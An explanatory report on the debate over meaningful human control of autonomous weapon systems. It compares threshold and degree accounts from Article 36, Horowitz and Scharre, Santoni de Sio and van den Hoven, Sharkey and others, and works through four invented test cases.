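# Is meaningful human control over weapons a threshold or a matter of degree?

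## What meaningful human control means and what is in dispute

Meaningful human control is human control over the use of force that is good enough morally or legally, whatever that requires. The phrase is used in the international debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaign groups hold that people must keep meaningful human control over every weapon, but they disagree about what kind of property it is. Some treat it as a threshold, so that a case either has it or lacks it, and no case that has it has more of it in any morally relevant sense. Others treat it as a matter of degree, so that one officer can have much more of it than another. Anyone who drafts a law has to take a side, because a treaty against weapons that lack meaningful human control needs a way to identify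 them.

### Autonomous weapons, the loop and the law of attack

The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. It covers weapons that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Governments have since agreed on a similar description in Geneva, where they discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari observes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the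 word "capable" makes the description broad.

Military writers also sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation without further involvement from the operator. These labels describe the operator's position but not how much the operator contributes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the idea of meaningful human control to the philosophy of science, makes the general point that a person can be in the loop without influencing or understanding the system.

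International humanitarian law (humanitarian law for short) governs the conduct of armed conflict, and three of its principles come up often in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those planning an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

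### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered circulation in April 2013 with *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the legal control of weapons. A minister had just assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. As Article 36 pointed out, somebody always sets the parameters of a mission. If that is enough for control, the two statements are compatible, and the minister's promise rules out nothing. The group therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which it explained in terms of information, positive action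 and accountability.

Article 36 conceded in the same paper that existing rules did not explicitly require any such thing, but later argued that they imply it. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) notes that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that this can only mean human beings. It infers that a machine may not pass from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, reads the same law more narrowly. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco argues that it requires weapons to comply with existing obligations, and that if a weapon passes a legal review of its compliance, there is little to suggest a further duty of human control.

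Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control", including governments that agreed on little else. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, records that many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion at a Geneva meeting in May 2014. The phrase required no technical knowledge and fitted existing law, but it left each of its words open to interpretation. "Control" can mean that an operator makes every critical decision, or that designers have built a weapon so reliable and predictable that nobody needs to approve individual targets. A government that wants to prohibit autonomous weapons and one that wants to buy them can therefore both endorse the phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credit it with "constructive ambiguity" and add that it lets negotiators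 avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But they think this ambiguity has left the requirement "little more than an empty box".

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls the phrase "meaningful human control" a placeholder and accepts that replacing "meaningful" with "sufficient" or "adequate" would leave the same question unanswered. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The wording was still flexible in September 2026, when Turkey, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, said it was ready to accept the expert group's report but put on record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond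 existing humanitarian law. In November 2026 a review conference gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument and, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, put off deciding whether it will be binding.

### Three components of control

A person who controls a weapon may have three things, and it is possible to have one without the others.

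The causal component is how much the human's actions affect whether, when and whom the weapon strikes. An operator whose abort command diverts a missile in flight has this kind of control, but would lose it if the wire to the abort button broke.

The epistemic component is how well the human understands the weapon, the target and the circumstances, and can foresee the effects. For example, a gunner might know that the truck on the screen carries ammunition and that the explosion will reach the school across the road.

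The normative component is how far the human has the authority, time and duty to decide based on moral and legal reasons, and can fairly be held responsible. It is strong for a squadron leader who is allowed to cancel a raid, has an hour to decide, and may later have to explain the decision to a court martial.

The causal and epistemic components come from the theory of moral responsibility. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) apply that theory to people who supervise AI systems of any kind. Their supervisor needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, because to avert a risk a person must have an action available that would avert it, know which action that is, be able to carry it through, and want to. On their account, the first three conditions make the supervisor morally responsible. They treat authority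 as something a supervisor typically has, not as a separate condition. That is a large assumption in an army, where a soldier may be able to stop a weapon but have no right to. This is the main reason for keeping a normative component separate.

The components are distinct but affect one another. Sterz and colleagues point out that a supervisor with a few seconds to react may not find out enough to act well, and that one with only a split second may not manage to press the button at all. A shortage of time, which counts here under the normative component, can therefore weaken the other two. There is also some evidence of a psychological link. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

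### Four positions

The simplest position is that control is either present or absent. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", and a definition of that form divides all weapons into two groups. Someone who takes this view can accept that some operators watch their screens more closely than others, but denies that such differences matter morally once control is present.

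Others place control on one scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels, adapted from Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a human selects the target and initiates the attack, and at the lowest, a programme does both, following a mission that somebody defined at activation. Such a scale ranks any two weapons against each other, but further argument is needed to show which levels are acceptable.

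A third group holds that control has several dimensions and that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation here. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to software weapons. They score a state from 0 to 1 on its ability to understand its weapon (weighted 0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit it afterwards (0.10), then add up the weighted scores. They stress that the weights are illustrative. For a target that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, the total must reach 0.875. A weapon that scores 0.60 on override and 1 on everything else passes with 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, even though the benchmark for override used in the calculation was about 0.93. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and ask for a check on each dimension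 as well as the total. This check introduces separate minimums, which each component must meet regardless of the others' scores, and so moves them some way from a pure trade-off.

Control may come in degrees and still have a required minimum. Sterz and colleagues take this view of oversight. They treat effectiveness as a continuum, but say that calling a supervisor effective means the supervisor is effective enough for the context. They do not specify how effective is enough.

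Article 36's position is hard to classify because it uses the language of both threshold and degree. In a 2016 paper, it wrote that "meaningful" expresses a threshold, which suggests that control is either present or absent, but it also referred to the extent of human control and to several factors that add to it. By 2017 it was arguing that any state that wants to retain "a certain degree of human control" should accept that a boundary exists, which suggests a required minimum. It also at least partly accepted that stricter limits on one aspect of control can compensate for looser limits on another, since it said that a weapon with a broad target description might need to operate in a smaller area and for a shorter time than a weapon with a narrow one.

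### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the parties are answering different questions: how much control a human has over an attack, whether that amount is morally enough, and what the law should demand. Drink-driving shows how the answers can differ. The alcohol in a driver's blood varies continuously, and reasonable people disagree about how much makes driving wrong, but the law still sets a specific limit. Similarly, a person can consistently hold that a commander's control is a matter of degree and that a treaty should set a threshold.

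Separating these questions also corrects a common misreading of the American position. The US government said in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. This rejects a single minimum for all weapons and operations, but it is compatible with a different minimum for each. Article 36 and Trabucco disagree only about what the law already requires, and they could do so even if they agreed on exactly how much control a given commander had.

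### Four test cases

This report compares the rival accounts using four invented cases. Each is limited to one person and the use of force in front of that person. The cases leave out any control that designers and campaign planners may have exercised earlier, which Trabucco thinks the debate neglects.

| Case | What happens | Component missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Approval case | An officer approves machine-proposed strikes, 20 seconds each, seeing little beyond the recommendation. | Epistemic weak; normative weak for want of time |
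| Area case | A commander launches a weapon that hunts radars in a known, uninhabited area for 30 minutes and cannot review single strikes. | Causal and epistemic weak as regards single strikes |
| No-recall case | A fully informed commander watches an attack that others launched and that nobody can stop. | Causal missing; normative largely gone with it |
| No-authority case | An operator understands the attack and has a working abort button, but is forbidden to refuse. | Normative missing |

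In the approval case, the causal component is satisfied, at least formally, because no strike goes ahead without the officer's approval. But the officer has few grounds for refusing and little time to look for any. Because a human approves every strike, the system is not an autonomous weapon system in the strict sense, so doubts about meaningful human control can arise well outside that class.

The area case is close to existing practice. UNIDIR mentions the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area and attacks without human approval of the specific target. The commander in the case knows the ground and decides whether the weapon flies, where and for how long, but does not choose which radar it hits or when. Area and duration can be adjusted by degrees, and Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, increasing them makes the weapon less predictable and so reduces control.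 In humanitarian law, one "attack" may include several strikes on several objects. The commander must make a legal judgement for each attack, so half an hour of hunting radars could require one judgement or six, depending on how the attacks are counted. Article 36 admits that the law alone does not settle where one attack stops and the next begins.

The commander in the no-recall case fully satisfies the epistemic component but cannot act on what they know. Sterz and colleagues would call this person a mere observer. The normative component is weaker too, since the commander has nothing left to decide and nobody could fairly blame them for a launch that others carried out.

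In the no-authority case, the operator has the knowledge and equipment to stop the weapon but no authority to do so under their orders. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody heeds what the supervisor does. The operator's button would stop the weapon, so the causal component of control is present in the physical sense. It is less clear that it is present in any other sense if the operator can be relied on to obey orders.

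## Definitions on which control is either meaningful or not

People who treat meaningful human control as either present or absent usually define it by a list of conditions, all of which must hold. If one condition is that the commander must act to start the attack, a commander who did not do so fails the test, however good their information is. Adding a condition can reduce the number of attacks that pass but cannot increase it.

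Most of these lists name necessary conditions and do not claim to be complete. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that its requirements "include, but are not necessarily limited to" the ones it named. Control is absent if an attack fails any condition on such a list, and it may still be absent if the attack meets them all, because there may be another condition that nobody has listed yet.

### The policy lists

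Article 36's 2013 list sets three requirements for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each object as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

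By 2016 Article 36's definition had four elements. The main addition was that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should also have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Human judgement and action should be timely, with the potential for timely intervention, and there should be accountability "to a certain standard". The group gave two premises for needing such a list. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in a substantive sense. These premises imply that control requires more than pressing a button, but they don't establish how much more it requires.

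Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, spell out the same four elements. A transparent system is one that an operator can question about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions, and a reliable one degrades gracefully when it malfunctions. Intervention may come from a human or from another system or process. However, orders from the operational or strategic level are not enough for meaningful control, they argue, because humanitarian law requires judgement about each attack, which they place at the tactical level. They list the existence of a "fundamental threshold" among the open questions, and they describe their elements as enhancing control, which suggests that control is a matter of degree.

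Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armed forces already use weapons, compared this with what campaigners were asking for, and arrived at three essential components. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon must be designed and tested, and the operators trained, to ensure effective control over its use. This list is easier to satisfy than Article 36's. It does not separately require that anyone be able to intervene after launch, and it treats accountability as something the components help to secure, whereas Article 36 makes it a condition.

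### A duty and a test for bans

In this debate, the phrase "meaningful human control" can state a duty of whoever attacks to keep such control over the attack, or it can identify the weapons that a treaty should ban. Masoud Zamani, in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), finds both uses in consecutive parts of Article 36's original paper and calls the result confusing.

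The duty applies to a particular use of a weapon, but a ban usually applies to a type. A munition that hunts radars may be under meaningful human control over an empty desert but not over a city, and a ban on the type cannot easily reflect that. Article 36 tried to accommodate this in 2016. It proposed defining lethal autonomous weapon systems as those operating with some autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control", and added that a system might be unacceptable either by design or by its manner of use. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, also builds the lack of control into the definition. Such weapons then lack meaningful human control by definition, and the remaining dispute is over which real weapons fit the description. UNIDIR had noticed a related problem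 in 2014. The phrase "meaningful human control" was circulating without Article 36's words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

An incomplete list of conditions for meaningful human control is more useful for a ban than for a duty. Failing a single condition is enough to show that a weapon lacks such control, but a commander under a duty cannot use an incomplete list to determine when they have done enough.

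People also disagree about what the duty adds to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe two views. On the first, control is a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with existing law. On the second, which they call maximalist, meaningful human control is a separate requirement, and a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if it could comply with every existing rule. The choice of definition matters much more on the maximalist view, because it is the only one on which a lack of control can make an otherwise lawful weapon illegal.

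### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical definition is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. The paper adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the mechanism in them that produced the action.

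The mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it must be able to recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that someone outside needs help, and knows that they ought to go, may be unable to leave the house. Their mechanism recognises the reason but does not act on it.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People own a mechanism if they see that their decisions affect the world, see that others may praise or blame them for this, and base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and so remains responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons come from someone else.

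Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a system made up of people and machines. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain "tracking" using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A sensor tracks the presence of children if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they were not. A good record is not enough, as their example of an image classifier shows. It correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves had been standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon must track the relevant facts in this sense and also change its behaviour when the reasons of the people behind it change.

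Ownership becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, neither satisfies the condition, even though between them they have all the understanding required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody has meaningful control in this case. Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink.

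Tracking is ambiguous, however, because the reasons involved could be motivating or normative, as Veluwenkamp (2022) shows in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Other writers had interpreted tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this separates the definition from the theory that made it plausible. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons but lack control, because the good reasons for stopping have no effect on them.

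If tracking concerns normative reasons, it becomes less useful for deciding whom to blame. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone, so showing that a weapon tracks the relevant reasons does not single anyone out. Veluwenkamp considers three solutions: rejecting those theories, going back to motivating reasons and finding some other justification for the definition, or leaving questions of responsibility entirely to tracing. Veluwenkamp prefers the third, which also helps with an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. They imagine a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and say that tracking holds because the weapon serves the commander's bad reasons. With normative reasons, tracking would presumably fail, but tracing still leads to the commander, who is clearly to blame.

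### The area case and the approval case

The commander in the area case knows the ground, launches the weapon and can be held accountable for it. That meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition, assuming adequate testing and training. Whether it meets the requirements listed by Article 36 and by Roff and Moyes depends on how one counts the attacks. Under a longer list, the same control could fail to qualify. For example, Zamani reports that the elements states submitted to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 include the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system, and some munitions cannot be called back once launched.

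Tracking probably holds in the area case, partly because of the location. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can secure tracking by arranging the environment. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. An uninhabited area does the same for a weapon that cannot recognise civilians. If a civilian repair crew drove in after 20 minutes, the weapon would not respond to them, but this may be too unlikely to count against it. Over 30 hours, that possibility would be harder to dismiss. Tracing leads to the commander if they understand the weapon.

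The officer in the approval case takes a positive action but lacks the information that Article 36 requires, and comes close to its example of someone pressing a fire button on a computer's prompting. The answer is less obvious under Horowitz and Scharre's list, because they say that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful human control, even though the pilot may have only seconds and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Having only twenty seconds and a screen therefore cannot be enough to disqualify the officer. The officer is disqualified for not knowing enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether the strike is lawful.

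Tracing does not lead to this officer either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a similar example from Baum and colleagues, in which a hiring manager rejects a candidate on the advice of an accredited system whose reasoning is hidden and which turns out to be biased. Baum and colleagues argue that the manager is not directly responsible for the discrimination, because the manager had no way of knowing that the rejection was discriminatory. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house because the software misidentified it is in much the same position.

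But tracing may lead to someone else, because the condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain. Tracking does not specify whose reasons the system must follow. If the targeting software responds well to the relevant reasons, and a senior commander understands its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its results, the strikes could meet both conditions even if the approving officer contributes nothing. Article 36 would still say that control was missing, because it asks about human judgement on each attack, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask about the whole system. The two accounts may disagree about the no-recall and no-authority cases for the same reason. Neither the watching commander nor the operator who may not refuse has control, but the attack may still trace back to whoever launched or ordered it.

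### The argument for a yes-or-no property

The argument that control is either meaningful or not has three premises: a prohibition requires a yes-or-no test, people can be blamed only if they were in control, and a person either made the decision to kill or did not.

Roff and Moyes support the premise about prohibitions, saying that policy generally needs boundaries and that drawing them means simplifying "a complex reality". That is a good reason for a law to contain a line, but it gives little support to the view that control itself has only two values, since there would be nothing to simplify if it did.

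The premise about blame concerns control more directly. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes an agent morally responsible, and cites Robert Sparrow's argument that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Similarly, Roff and Moyes explain that under the law of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over those subordinates, so a court has to decide whether they did. But a yes-or-no verdict of responsibility might depend on how much control a person had. Fischer and Ravizza require only "moderate" responsiveness to reasons, and responsiveness comes in degrees.

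The premise about decisions is the best candidate for a real threshold, because it does not depend on what courts or treaties need. It is hard to see how a person could partly make a decision to kill. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, hold that an operator must always take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because on their account a person can have control from far away and long before the attack.

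A more basic difficulty is what counts as making the decision. If pressing the button is enough, the officer in the approval case makes every decision, and the premise allows what Article 36 wanted to exclude. If the decision must be informed, whether the premise is met depends on how much the person knew, which is a matter of degree. It also matters which decision the premise refers to. In the area case, a person decided to attack the radars in that area, but nobody decided to hit a particular radar at a particular moment. The premise does set a real but low threshold, because it rules out a weapon that sets its own military objectives, which no human has decided to attack in any sense.

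### Gradable words in the conditions

The conditions also contain words of degree, such as "adequate", "sufficient" and "timely". Roff and Moyes say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that in practice someone may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds to the world. In an example from Article 36, a weapon attacks a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are close together in an area that the commander knows, a single legal judgement may be reasonable. As they spread out, the commander knows less about the ground between them, and the judgement eventually becomes unreasonable, at a point that Article 36 does not specify.

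One reply is that a yes-or-no verdict can depend on a continuous quantity, as a drink-driving verdict depends on blood alcohol level. Roff and Moyes add that any decision about how much control is enough will be a political choice.

This is enough to defend a yes-or-no verdict, whatever one thinks about the puzzle of vague boundaries. It does not show that extra control stops mattering once the conditions hold, which a threshold property requires. Article 36's account, which mixes the language of threshold and degree, suggests that extra control still matters. Each element of the account adds to the extent of control and has its own test of sufficiency, so the account in effect sets separate minimums on several scales.

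### Ordinary crewed operations

A demanding definition may also exclude attacks that almost nobody regards as uncontrolled. Ekelhof makes this point in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, using research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The post describes a routine strike on a military compound by a crewed F-16 fighter carrying satellite-guided bombs. Staff at headquarters have already validated the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The night is cloudy with heavy rain, so the pilot will not normally see the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis.

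Ekelhof considers a pilot who presses a switch when a computer suggests it, but who expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful control. It is better, Ekelhof argues, to ask how the military organisation ensures control, because it distributes the important decisions among many people at different stages. Ekelhof accepts that meaningful human control might still set a threshold for acceptable conduct, as long as people understand that control as distributed.

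Horowitz and Scharre would change the definition to fit existing practice. In Just Security, they argue that a definition that rules out many weapons used without controversy for decades must fail to capture what is new about autonomy. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to identify a new problem, but long use does not prove that a practice is acceptable. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape expectations.

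Distributed control is a better reply, though it requires Roff and Moyes to relax one of their rules. They do not allow a person at the operational level to supply control that is missing at the tactical level, and in Ekelhof's example the legal work happens at the operational level. But the people there examined this particular compound and the likely harm from the strike, so the attack received its own human judgement, which is the purpose of the rule. The approval case may be different, because if nobody else has examined the targets, the officer has no earlier judgement to rely on. A binary definition can therefore accept the F-16 strike and still reject the approval case, as long as it covers everyone involved in the attack.

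### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a problem for tracking in particular. Kozlovski takes tracking reasons to mean that a system must identify the relevant ones, weigh them and act on the result. But sometimes the reasons make neither of two options better and don't make them equally good, which Kozlovski calls "reasons underdetermination". Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. In a military example, an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give every factor a number and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski considers this absurd, because the difficulty does not come from a lack of information or computing power. If there is no best response, it is unclear what a system would have to do to track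 the reasons.

Existing refinements of the theory do not solve this. Veluwenkamp's correction does not help, because normative reasons can fail to settle a choice just as motivating ones can. Limiting in advance which reasons a system considers does not help either, because the remaining reasons may still conflict. Another proposal ranks reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, but Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a value assumes a common unit that may not exist.

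The problem affects the law of attack directly, because a proportionality judgement weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Article 36 similarly said in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies and that finding it takes a moral judgement.

A defender of tracking could reply that a system needs only to stay within the options the reasons permit. Destroying an occupied apartment block to hit one empty lorry would be wrong on any reasonable weighing, and a weapon that did so would fail to track the reasons. In the area case there are no civilians to weigh against the radars, so the answer is fairly clear. This reply limits the problem to the cases in between, where there may be no definite answer to whether a system has tracked the reasons.

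Someone still has to choose in those cases. Kozlovski describes two ways to do this but leaves open whether either would work for AI systems. One is to adopt a more precise version of the standard, even if the choice of version is arbitrary. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can commit themselves to one of the options and so create a new reason for it. If a programmer chooses the precise standard in advance, a person has made the choice, but without knowing the particular attack. If Chang is right, someone who faces the actual options may have to make the choice. The officer in the approval case sees little beyond the machine's recommendation and may not know there was a choice to make.

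## Accounts that place human control on a single scale

Conditions that use words such as "adequate" and "timely" can be met to different degrees. One response is to ask how much control an officer has, rather than whether the officer has meaningful control. Any single scale can rank two attacks by the degree of human control. But the proposed scales measure different things, from who picks the target to how often the human departs from the machine's advice, and they give different results for the four test cases.

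### Levels of automation and levels of control

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels, running from human control to full automation, which replaced a popular view at the time that a machine was either automated or not.

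Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, produced a shorter list for weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, does not name Sheridan and Verplank, but adapts the research tradition that grew up around their levels. It studies supervisory control, in which a human directs and monitors a machine that does part of the work. Sharkey's levels run from the most human control to the least:

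1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Sharkey defends this order with the psychology of judgement. People can reason quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and stress or hurry easily disrupts deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they tend to accept whatever a computer suggests and do not look for missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, for example, when a glance around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. At level 3, the human starts from the machine's answer, which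 encourages automatic reasoning. At level 4, the human is also short of time, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. Sharkey therefore accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the human actually deliberates, and rejects the rest, which turns the ranking into a required minimum.

The psychology supports the ranking only if other things are equal, because it concerns deliberation, and people working at the same level can deliberate more or less. Sharkey sees this at level 2, where a ranked list may lead a hurried operator to take the top entry. An officer at level 3 who has an hour and a separate set of reconnaissance photographs can deliberate more than an operator at level 2 who has ten seconds to pick from a list. A commander can also fit the label of level 1 without having all the control in Sharkey's full description of it, which includes awareness of the target area at the time of the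 attack and a means of calling the attack off. A commander who chooses a target from last week's photographs and fires a missile that nobody can recall has neither.

Small differences in wording also affect which level a person falls under. In the version Amoroso and Tamburrini use, the human at level 4 supervises the program and can abort the attack, with no mention of limited time. That level then includes a supervisor with an hour to object as well as one with three seconds.

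In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) raises a different complaint, about the ten original levels. He argues that a single line from human control to automation wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it lets a surgeon make more precise incisions than an unaided hand could. A land mine has almost no automation, and nobody controls whom it kills. Shneiderman therefore draws automation and human control as separate axes. He also reports that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, which suggests that Sheridan's ambitions for them were modest.

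Shneiderman's argument shows that one cannot measure human control by measuring automation and subtracting. A scale of control must measure something about the human's influence directly. The argument is still compatible with a single scale, since control has only one axis in Shneiderman's own diagram.

### Immediate intentions and distant plans

The tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, suggests another scale, because some reasons are closer than others to what the system does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply this idea to cars that can switch between manual and automatic driving. A car turning right may be responding to the driver's intention to steer right, the driver's plan to go home, or a traffic law that expresses the values of a whole society. They order these reasons by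 "proximity". More distant reasons are usually earlier and more complex, and they affect the car through nearer ones, as when a plan to go home leads to a series of intentions to turn. Only the relative order matters, so even if a vehicle on Mars obeys an operator on Earth after a delay of 14 minutes, the intention to steer is still a nearer reason than the plan for the mission.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car was responsive to its driver's immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. It was much less responsive to his more distant intention to arrive safely, because it missed the lorry and had no system for pulling over if he did not intervene. They conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control, and that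 better automation sometimes does.

On Sharkey's levels, the approval case is at level 3 and the area case, as regards single strikes, is at level 5, but this conclusion gives anyone who cares most about plans and values a reason to reverse that order. In the approval case, the weapon's behavior matches the officer's immediate intention perfectly, since it never strikes without approval. But if the software has mistaken a family house for a command post, the strike goes against the officer's more distant aim of sparing civilians, and nothing in the system corrects the mistake. In the area case, the weapon's behavior matches no intention about any particular radar, but it does carry out the commander's plan to destroy the radars in that area within half an hour.

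The proximity scale ranks reasons, not amounts of control, so it does not determine which order is right. It does not imply that a weapon that follows a plan is under more control than one that follows an immediate intention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule for conflicts: the system should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. They illustrate it with a driver who passes an accident late at night and wants to get home. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plans.

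The car does what the law requires, so society has gained control over it, but John has lost control. The operator in the no-authority case is in much the same position, with the army's orders in place of the duty to rescue. Whether this counts as a high or a low degree of human control depends on which humans are meant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow. Ranking attacks on their scale would require settling that disagreement and then deciding how much each kind of reason counts.

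### How easily a person would have responded

People can also be placed on a scale. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, accept Fischer and Ravizza's moderate responsiveness to reasons as the minimum for responsibility and argue that people above it can still be more or less responsible.

In Coates and Swenson's main example, two friends each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia is depressed and could hardly get off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. A person passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for reacting to reasons if there is some possible situation in which that person, reasoning in the same way, would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Both friends pass, because either would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire. But Thomas would also have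 left if the film had been slightly duller. Coates and Swenson hold that a person is more responsible the more similar the actual situation is to the nearest possible one in which the person responds to such a reason.

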